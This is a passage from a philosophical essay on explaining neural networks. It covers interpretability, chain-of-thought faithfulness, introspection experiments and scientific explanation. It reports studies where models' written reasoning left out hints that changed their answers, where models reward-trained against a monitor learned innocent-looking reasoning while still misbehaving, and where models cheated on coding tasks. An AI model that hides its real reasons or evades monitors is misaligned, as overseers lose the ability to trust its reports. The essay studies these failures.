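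In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

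Méloux and colleagues then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could be carrying them out. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network's units that passed every interchange test, including at least one match for each algorithm.

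The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match of the second kind. The numbers fell as a network had to learn more logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because it had fewer units available for each. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

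They acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should have to show why.

### Whether rival explanations must be false

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true.

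Network B is an example. Its output is g1 + g2 − g3, and we can group this sum in two ways:

- (g1 − g3) + g2
- g1 + (g2 − g3)

The difference g1 − g3 is 1 only for an applicant with an income and a home but no guarantor, and g2 is 1 for anyone with an income and a guarantor. We could therefore describe B as approving people who pass one of these two checks. Using the second grouping, we could equally describe it as checking for an income and a home, and for an income and a guarantor but no home. If we count any output of 1 or more as approval, both descriptions pass every interchange test, including tests that combine values from two different sources. They are different algorithms, but both correctly describe the same sum, so it would be false to say that B uses one and not the other.

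Several circuits can likewise each be enough to produce a network's output. Suppose a bank runs two copies of network A side by side and approves anyone either copy approves. Each copy is a perfect circuit, because it makes every decision correctly when the other is deleted. Each is therefore enough to produce the bank's decisions, though the decisions don't depend on it alone. The 85 circuits in the XOR network are like the two sufficient reasons for approving our applicant with three yeses, and researchers go wrong if they present any one circuit as the only one.

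So an explanation can be true even if it isn't the only one. If two explanations imply different results for some intervention, at least one is false, and a researcher can usually find out which by carrying out the intervention. If they imply the same results for every possible intervention, it is hard to see what causal claim they differ on. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

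Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions on a large network, so two explanations may both pass every test so far and still predict different results for the next one. In that case, both explanations remain because the tests have ruled out so little. Many of the 45,543 interpretations probably remain for this reason, since Méloux and colleagues tested them only against the activations that occur when the circuit runs normally. The false description of network B, which left out g3, would have looked equally good under such limited testing.

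Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They hold that each network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its internal structure, and they adapt a well-known argument for believing in scientific theories. The original argument is that it would be a miracle if a theory made so many successful predictions without being roughly true. Likewise, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if it were badly wrong.

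This argument is a good reason to believe an explanation that has passed many demanding tests, but not to believe it is the only correct one. If 159 matches between algorithm and network all pass, the argument applies equally to each of them. It can justify believing what they agree on, such as what the output will be after a given swap, but not that one of them is the network's real algorithm.

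## Can a language model truthfully explain its own output?

If a bank used a language model to decide on loans, Vera could ask the model why it had refused her. It would almost certainly answer clearly, but we would still need a reason to think the answer was true.

A language model can explain an answer by writing out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by describing afterwards how it reached the answer. The model generates text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it, while an account written afterwards cannot. But the model also computes its answer from the question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

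Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. They found that 217 relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause of the answer, and it must be sound by standards such as logic. The last condition seems out of place, as they partly concede, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. The first condition is hard to test. Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working on the square root of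 144, and the model still answered 12. But networks often have several routes to an answer and can use another when researchers block one, so the deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The attribution graph instead showed the model combining two parallel calculations to get 95. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5.

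The reply is a good justification of the answer, but it seems to be mostly false as an explanation. It is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The graph is also incomplete, so it could have missed a carrying step. The evidence for the last-digit calculation is stronger. In another task that used the same features, the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" ones, and the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8.

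Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, and nothing in this process makes its explanation match how it adds.

The researchers found similar mismatches in reasoning written before an answer. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and a user had suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which leads to 4, but internally it had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. The written steps reverse this order by deriving the answer from the cosine, much as someone might derive a flagpole's height from its shadow. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to lead to the new one. But for the square root of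 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, as it had written, and it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's internal steps takes a lot of work, so researchers mostly use a simpler test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, though a few answers may switch by chance. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

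Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which companies train specifically to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

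In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The six hints for a question all pointed to the same wrong answer. Of the 10,276 answers that switched when a hint was added, 7,161 (70%) came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not have consistently higher rates.

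Young graded the responses in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any response with certain keywords, such as "professor", and passed the rest to three other language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 79% | 88% |
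| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Data tags in the question give this answer | 70% | 60% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |

The large gap for the professor probably reflects the difference between mentioning a hint and reporting its influence. A model might write that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then produce an argument for C that it would not have produced without the hint. This output mentions the hint but gives a false account of why the model chose C.

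The rates also depend on the details of the test, including the kind of hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young thinks this is because the new hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and that the model may also have changed. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

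People who read only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning.

Companies often show users only a summary of a newer model's reasoning, which makes this test harder for outsiders to run. Anthropic writes in its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's written reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This claim about prediction is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an answer without explaining why the model gave it. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is C" predicts the answer C very well, even if a hint was the real reason for both.

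### Is leaving out a hint the same as lying about it?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as false, and so count too much written reasoning as unfaithful.

They first took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In some settings the model's answer changed in more than half of the cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer. They then generated many responses to each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention a professor's hint was close to 90%. For two others it stayed below 50%, and more attempts barely raised it for less obvious hints. This suggests that some models can report the hint but often don't. But this doesn't help a person who receives only one response, because a response that omits the hint is no truer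 if another response mentions it.

Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question without the hint and x′ the question with it. Let c and c′ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and p the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

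The direct effect measures how the answer changes when we add the hint but keep the reasoning the model gave without it. The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when we remove the hint but keep the reasoning it led to. Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect, so the reasoning did influence the models' answers.

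This weakens the rationalization objection to a model's own words, but it doesn't make those words a full explanation. Suppose a model cites two facts about the question to argue for answer C, but would have argued for A if no professor had favoured C. It may have chosen C partly because of those facts. But a reader will naturally conclude that the model would have chosen C without the professor, which is false. Leaving out the professor misleads in the same way as telling Vera only that she has no home.

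The hint's influence is also often detectable early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, these classifiers predicted its use of a hint as accurately as another language model could after reading all of the reasoning.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

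Hint tests may understate how faithful written reasoning can be, because a model that has been given an answer doesn't need to work one out. Some tasks are too long for a model to finish in the fixed number of layers it runs for each piece of text, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as most people do when they multiply large numbers. Barez and colleagues discuss the argument that written reasoning in such tasks is part of the computation, so the answer depends on it. They accept that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. Written reasoning of this kind has helped researchers catch models cheating on programming tasks.

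But a model may need to write text to solve a problem even when the text doesn't describe how it solves it. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that some models could solve problems they otherwise failed if they first wrote a string of meaningless dots, which gave them room for more computation. Training can also make the text a less accurate account of the computation. Bowen Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, and the models learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving.

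The argument also covers only the steps that the task requires. A model might have to write out a long calculation of Vera's ability to repay, and every number in it might affect the result, but the calculation still wouldn't show why the model used a pessimistic forecast of her income.

### Reporting an injected thought

Some experiments directly test whether models can report their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected known concepts into several Claude models. To find the pattern for "all caps", he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had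 written anything from which it could have inferred this.

With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that they may invent details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". *Latent Introspection* (2026) also concludes that models can detect injected concepts, but asking them directly barely reveals this ability. In its basic test, an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the internal state while keeping the visible text fixed, and interprets its results as evidence that models process information about that state before they report it.

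Other results are less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, so the models seemed to have no special access to their own probabilities.

Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, that would not be enough to explain its output. A correct report that the concept of shouting is active identifies one of the model's states, but does not show whether that state affected its answer.

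### Truth and access

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, and to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. He also requires that the state influence the report internally, so that the model isn't just reading its own earlier output, and that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it.

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being grounded in its internal state, or grounded but inaccurate. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. The model normally described the word as an accident, but if they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it described the word as intended. That report depended on the model's internal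 state but was wrong about where the word had come from.

A self-report only needs to be true to be factive. Suppose the bank's model generates a message saying that it refused Tomas because he has no steady income, and that is the actual reason. The explanation is factive even if the model has merely learned to produce that sentence for every refused applicant without a steady income. Requiring the model to have access to the cause as well would confuse the truth of an explanation with our grounds for believing it, which Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished.

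A model's access to the cause of its output matters because it gives us grounds for believing the model's explanation. If a fault made the software refuse everyone, the same model would still send Tomas the same sentence, which would then be false, whereas a model whose reports depended on the actual cause would send him a different one. Until researchers can show that a model's reports reliably depend on the actual cause, its explanation of a decision is a hypothesis that someone has to test, for instance by rerunning Tomas's application with an income.

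Barez and colleagues think it is fair to hold language models to a higher standard of truthful explanation than people, who also give false reasons for what they do. In important matters, we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence. Training can also teach a model to hide its real reasons, which we don't normally train people to do. Finally, we can inspect a model's activations, whereas we have no right to inspect a person's thoughts at will.

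## Does a true account of a network explain anything in the world?

Careful people may tend both to buy homes and to repay loans, so a network that predicts repayment may rely on home ownership even if owning a home doesn't make people repay. That reliance would explain why the network gave a renter a low score, but not why she later missed her payments.

This gap didn't arise when the network made the loan decisions itself, because explaining its output more or less explained the decision. In science, the output is usually a prediction about something else, such as a disease or a storm, and scientists want to explain the disease or the storm.

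### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that people can understand a phenomenon by means of a model they don't understand. She thinks the main limit on our understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her argument starts from a very simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. He repeated this until no more moves were needed. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed every coin to be in the minority among its neighbours.

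This is a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could have come about. It shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation would identify what actually segregated a real city. When Schelling published his model, nobody had evidence that people moved house for this reason, and limited evidence appeared only years later. If researchers had found that institutional racism was responsible everywhere, the model would have explained no real segregation, although its workings would have been just as clear.

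Sullivan also argues that ignorance of a model's details can be harmless. A climate model might need to calculate factorials (5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and programmers can write this calculation in different ways. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which way they chose.

She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. It improved predictive accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that the records were misleading because doctors routinely screen healthy people for diabetes. Deep Patient therefore seemed to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which don't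 cause disease. Sullivan thinks the network can suggest hypotheses about why people fall ill but doesn't yet explain why they do.

The second network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is much lower. Sullivan thinks this network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training pictures showed.

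The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network doesn't help us understand why people differ in sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

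### Does opacity matter after all?

These examples support Sullivan's claim that evidence about the link matters. They don't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque. To find out whether opacity limits understanding, we would have to compare networks that differ in how opaque they are.

Räz and Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's view is right only for a weak notion of understanding. According to Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test* (2025), Räz and Beisbart think networks can directly give scientists objectual understanding, which means understanding a subject as a whole by grasping how its parts are connected, though the connections may be mere correlations. Explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happens, is more demanding. Räz and Beisbart argue that we can't get it from a network without knowing which features the network uses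 and how it combines them.

This seems right about features. Researchers who don't know which features Deep Patient relies on don't know which link to look for evidence of. We can reject the theory about faces partly because we know the network used grooming. Sullivan could accept much of this. She says a model would be a problem if we knew only its inputs and outputs, and she expects saliency maps to reveal enough about the features, although these maps have proved less trustworthy than she assumed. In later work, she writes that what matters is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on, rather than its inner details.

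Boge and Mosig agree that we need to know the features but deny that we need to know how the network combines them. In one example, physicists trained a network to pick out interesting particle collisions and suspected that it had learned certain physical quantities by itself. Adding those quantities to the training data hardly improved the network, while removing all information about them ruined its performance. The physicists had found out what information the network used without learning anything about its internal steps.

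Another objection to Sullivan is that we can have a strong link and still no explanation. Boge uses AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, to argue that Sullivan's diagnosis "does not go far enough". AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, so a great deal of evidence links it to real proteins. But a prediction of the final shape doesn't explain how the protein folds into it.

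Jensen, in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), proposes that the real obstacle is mechanism uncertainty. On this view, a network can show that one thing carries information about another while we remain ignorant of the causes that connect them. Jensen also thinks Sullivan overstates how much networks explain, including how far they give how-possibly explanations. Deep Patient, for example, shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but it doesn't identify a possible cause of schizophrenia, whereas Schelling's model at least described a process that could segregate a city.

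### Does the network contain an explanation?

Boge is more pessimistic in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2021), which argues that deep networks are instruments in a sense that makes them non-explanatory. They may predict new phenomena, but scientists must then themselves find the concepts to explain those phenomena. As Beisbart describes Boge's reasoning, a network's variables and weights have no content about what it predicts. Beisbart replies that they might still contain explanatory information, and that the difficulty is finding out whether they do.

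He proposes five conditions for understanding why something happened:

- **Explanation:** there is an argument that leads to the explanandum without irrelevant information. It must also contain something explanatory, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- **Correctness:** the explanation is true, or at least fits the evidence in its central respects.
- **Acceptance:** the person accepts it.
- **Ability:** the person can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.
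- **Justification:** the person has good reasons for accepting it.

Beisbart leaves open how much truth the second condition demands, so that philosophers who disagree about idealization can all use his list. He applies it to scientists who have trained a network and used it successfully but know little else about it. In one of his examples, researchers trained an ensemble of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model. We can write a network's forecast as an argument:

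1. At a certain time, the temperature, pressure and other quantities had the values x.
2. Their later values depend on x in the way given by the function f, which the network computes.
3. So at the later time they have the values y.

Both premises may be true, but nothing in the argument is recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. For a conventional weather simulation, the second premise would contain the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and explain many things besides the weather. To get an explanation from the network, we would have to break f down into similar claims about the air, and scientists usually don't know how. Listing the weights, as Erasmus and colleagues would, states f in full but doesn't help us do this, because each weight describes the network and not the air.

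According to Beisbart, the other conditions then also become hard to meet. Scientists can believe that the network contains a correct explanation, but they can't reason with an explanation they don't have. Similarly, someone who believes that a friend knows where the party is can't find it from that belief alone.

A possible counterexample is a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and moons and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed some of its parts to represent forces. This is a fair description, but they got out more than they put in, since they hadn't specified the masses or how gravity depends on distance. The case suggests that scientists who already have part of an explanation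 can use a network to find more of it.

Beisbart also considers whether predictive success alone could be enough. If a network made correct predictions over an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to believe that it had not picked up the relevant laws or causes. He has no objection in principle to this reasoning, but he thinks present networks succeed over too narrow a range, so they may be using only correlations.

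### Oh and Jin's argument

Oh and Jin argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. They write f for the phenomenon, h for the network trained to predict it, and g for an explanation of the network. Scientists often move from "g is faithful to h" and "h is reliable about f" to a claim about how f works. Oh and Jin's argument against this has four steps:

1. To measure reliability, we compare the network's predictions with what happens.
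2. To measure faithfulness, we compare the explanation with the network.
3. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. So two networks can both get perfect marks even if only one of them works as the phenomenon does.

Our two loan networks can illustrate this if we use them to predict people's decisions. Suppose a committee at another bank follows the same rule. One clerk checks whether the applicant has a home or a guarantor and writes "yes" or "no" on a slip. A second clerk reads the slip and approves the loan if the answer is yes and the applicant has a steady income. Researchers who have never seen the committee at work train a network to predict its decisions and might end up with either network A or network B.

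| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the committee's decisions | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Is our account of the network's steps true of the network? | yes | yes |
| Is the same account true of the committee? | yes | no |

The researchers can fill in the first two rows by studying the network and the committee's decisions, but for the last row they have to find out something about the clerks. They could, for example, put Tomas's slip in Vera's file. His slip is marked yes because he owns a home, and Vera has an income, so the second clerk would approve her. If the clerks instead worked like network B, with one checking for an income and a home and the other for an income and a guarantor, Vera and Tomas would each have two slips marked no, and swapping them would change nothing. We used the same test to tell the networks apart, but here the researchers have to perform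 it on the committee.

Real networks also go wrong in ways that are easier to detect. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some regions with no sign of disease, including the markers that show the body's left and right sides. When the researchers swapped these markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks relied on the markers because the two groups of X-rays came from different sources. At new hospitals, where this pattern no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps correctly showed what the networks used, but people needed to know something about X-rays and their sources to recognise that a marker has nothing to do with the disease.

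Testing at more hospitals won't expose a misleading feature if it accompanies the disease at all of them. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients sit or lie for an X-ray might be such a feature. A network that used posture would then make the same predictions at every hospital as one that used the disease. Researchers could tell the two networks apart with an X-ray of a sick patient in the posture of a healthy one. If they can't find one, they have to create it, for instance by adding signs of disease to an image while leaving the posture unchanged. To do this they must already know what the disease looks like. *Position*, a 2026 paper on scientific discovery with machine learning, claims more generally that many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the same observations.

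### How strong is the argument?

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a reliable process can justify our beliefs even if we don't know how it works. They might say that a reliable network doesn't need to share any structure with the phenomenon. Oh and Jin agree about predictions. A doctor, for example, may be justified in believing a reliable network's diagnosis. But their answer, which seems sufficient, is that scientists who explain a network usually want to know about causes or mechanisms, and its record of correct predictions isn't a record of correct claims about those.

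One step of Oh and Jin's argument is too strong. Suppose the researchers happen to have network A and correctly conclude that the committee works in two stages. Oh and Jin say that they are merely lucky, because network B would have scored equally well on reliability and faithfulness but led them to a false conclusion. They infer that these scores can't justify the belief. But a positive medical test can justify a diagnosis even though some healthy people test positive, as long as false positives are rare enough. Likewise, if most reliable networks worked as their targets do, reliability would be good evidence of shared structure. We could learn whether most of them do only by examining many phenomena whose workings we already know, so Oh and Jin are still right that we need information from outside the network.

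The argument also applies to some claims about the world more than others. Both networks correctly imply that the committee would have approved Vera if she had had a guarantor. If we know that a network's predictions remain correct when someone deliberately changes the inputs, we can use it to learn what the outcome depends on, even if its intermediate steps differ from those in the world. This is a kind of factive explanation, and a valuable one in many sciences. Oh and Jin's warning still matters because researchers usually check a network only against cases they have observed. The bank's network might predict every existing borrower correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if the bank gave houses to people who rent.

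Oh and Jin argue that building causal knowledge into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because scientists still supply that knowledge, only earlier. This approach also settles only part of the question. A design might force a network to calculate whether the applicant has a home or a guarantor before checking for an income, but the network could still do that first calculation differently from the clerk.

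Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and faithfulness aren't enough to support a how-actually explanation of the phenomenon. They add that even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test it, before it deserves attention. Otherwise we can't tell a possible cause from an accident of the data.

### Putting explanations to the test

Boge and Mosig are more optimistic. They think a saliency map or a set of Shapley values can help scientists form a hypothesis about the world, provided the scientists combine it with what they already know. But Boge and Mosig don't claim that the map or the values alone explain anything in the world. They think the hypothesis should meet the same standard as any other scientific explanation, which for them means making testable predictions.

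Ideally, a test should favour the hypothesis over its rivals. To make this precise, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible new observation, the power of H to explain E, given what we already know, is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

where P(H | E) is the probability of H if we observe E. The result is between −1 and 1, and is 0 if E is irrelevant to H. A good test is one where H would explain a certain result well and its rival would explain the absence of that result.

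Many apparent tests do not show that an account of a network explains anything in the world. In 2022, David Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images and mapped the regions that influenced it most. They then stained the tissue with dyes that make tumours visible and found that the mapped regions matched the tumours. Boge and Mosig regard this as a real test of the claim that the network responds to tumours, but we learn nothing new about cancer from it.

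Another example is a network that identifies bowel tumours with a certain defect in DNA repair. Its maps highlighted areas rich in mucus, which scientists already knew was linked to this defect. This explanation does concern the disease, but the researchers used the accepted theory to interpret the maps, so the maps' agreement with the theory was not an independent test of it.

### From Shapley values to caffeine

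Boge and Mosig's most successful example is a 2021 study of potential drug molecules by Christian Feldmann and colleagues. Some act on one protein in the body and others act on two, which can be useful in a medicine. Chemists want to know what makes the difference.

In an earlier study, Feldmann and Jürgen Bajorath trained programs to distinguish single-target from dual-target molecules for one pair of proteins, then tested them on other pairs. The programs usually did no better than guessing. This suggested that no single structure makes molecules act on two proteins in general, although a different structure might do so for each pair.

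For the new study, the researchers trained random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. These are not neural networks, but one can calculate Shapley values for both. The features were small arrangements of atoms and the bonds between them. For each dual-target molecule, the researchers found the features that contributed most to the prediction "dual target". They then selected the features that came up most often across these molecules and marked them on drawings of the molecules. In several cases the marked atoms formed a recognisable unit, which in one case was caffeine within a larger molecule.

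The forests' errors were further evidence that they relied on caffeine. A few single-target molecules also contained it, and the forests misclassified almost all of them as dual-target. These molecules show that containing caffeine doesn't guarantee two targets, so a claim that it does would be roughly true of the forests' predictions but false of the chemistry.

A weaker hypothesis remained, that caffeine helps certain molecules act on two proteins. Its rival was that caffeine just happened to be common among the dual-target molecules in this dataset. Suppose we think the two hypotheses are equally likely, and that a separate group of caffeine-based molecules has a 90% chance of acting on both proteins if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. If the new group does act on both, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. Its explanatory power for this result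 is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and its rival's is −0.8.

Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature instead of running a new experiment. They found a 2008 laboratory study by Judey Pretorius and colleagues of caffeine-based molecules clearly distinct from those in their own dataset. These molecules acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Although the result was thirteen years old, it could still count as a test because Feldmann's team had not used it to form their hypothesis.

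Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left was that dual action is connected to caffeine. The 2008 result counts against the idea that caffeine's importance was an accident of one dataset. It is weaker evidence that caffeine causes the dual action, because the molecules in that study were variants of caffeine with a particular kind of side chain, which might have been responsible for one of the two effects. Studying only molecules that contain caffeine can't rule this out. Boge and Mosig suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both proteins, or comparing a varied group of molecules that contain caffeine with a varied group that don't.

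Sullivan thinks a model can go on explaining a phenomenon after scientists have confirmed the link between them. This is plausible for Schelling's checkerboard, because the moves of the coins represent the process that segregates a city. But if the further tests showed that caffeine matters, chemists would explain the dual action by how caffeine binds to the two proteins, without mentioning the random forests. Their explanation would be just as true if the forests had never relied on caffeine.

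## What can be done where no true explanation is available?

A bank that can't find a true and usable explanation of its network can either replace the network with a model that people can read, or keep the network and rely on evidence that its outputs are usually right. Our bank should replace its network, since its rule fits in one sentence and doesn't require a network.

### Models that people can read

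Rudin thinks this is usually possible for important decisions. A readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to fit a second model that might misdescribe it. Her main example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least half a percentage point.

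*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) applied CORELS to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. In most of its ten runs, it produced this list or an equivalent one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
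3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Lists of this kind made correct predictions for 66.5% of the people held back for testing, and COMPAS, the proprietary model that American courts use, did so for 66.0%. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everyone would have been correct about 54% of the time.

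The list makes true explanations easy to give. If a 40-year-old woman has five earlier offences, the model predicts a new charge because she has more than three, and no other fact about her could have changed that. An explainer would still mislead a 19-year-old man with five earlier offences by telling him that his age and sex were the reason for his prediction. The first rule settles it, but the third would have given the same result at any age. The explainer also needs the right list. Rudin prints the second age range as 21–23, so the two published versions disagree about a 23-year-old with two earlier offences.

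Rudin calls COMPAS a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and she says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that a short public list can match a secret model with more than 130 inputs, but not that it can match a deep network. With so many inputs, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and a defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to notice.

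### Do readable models cost accuracy?

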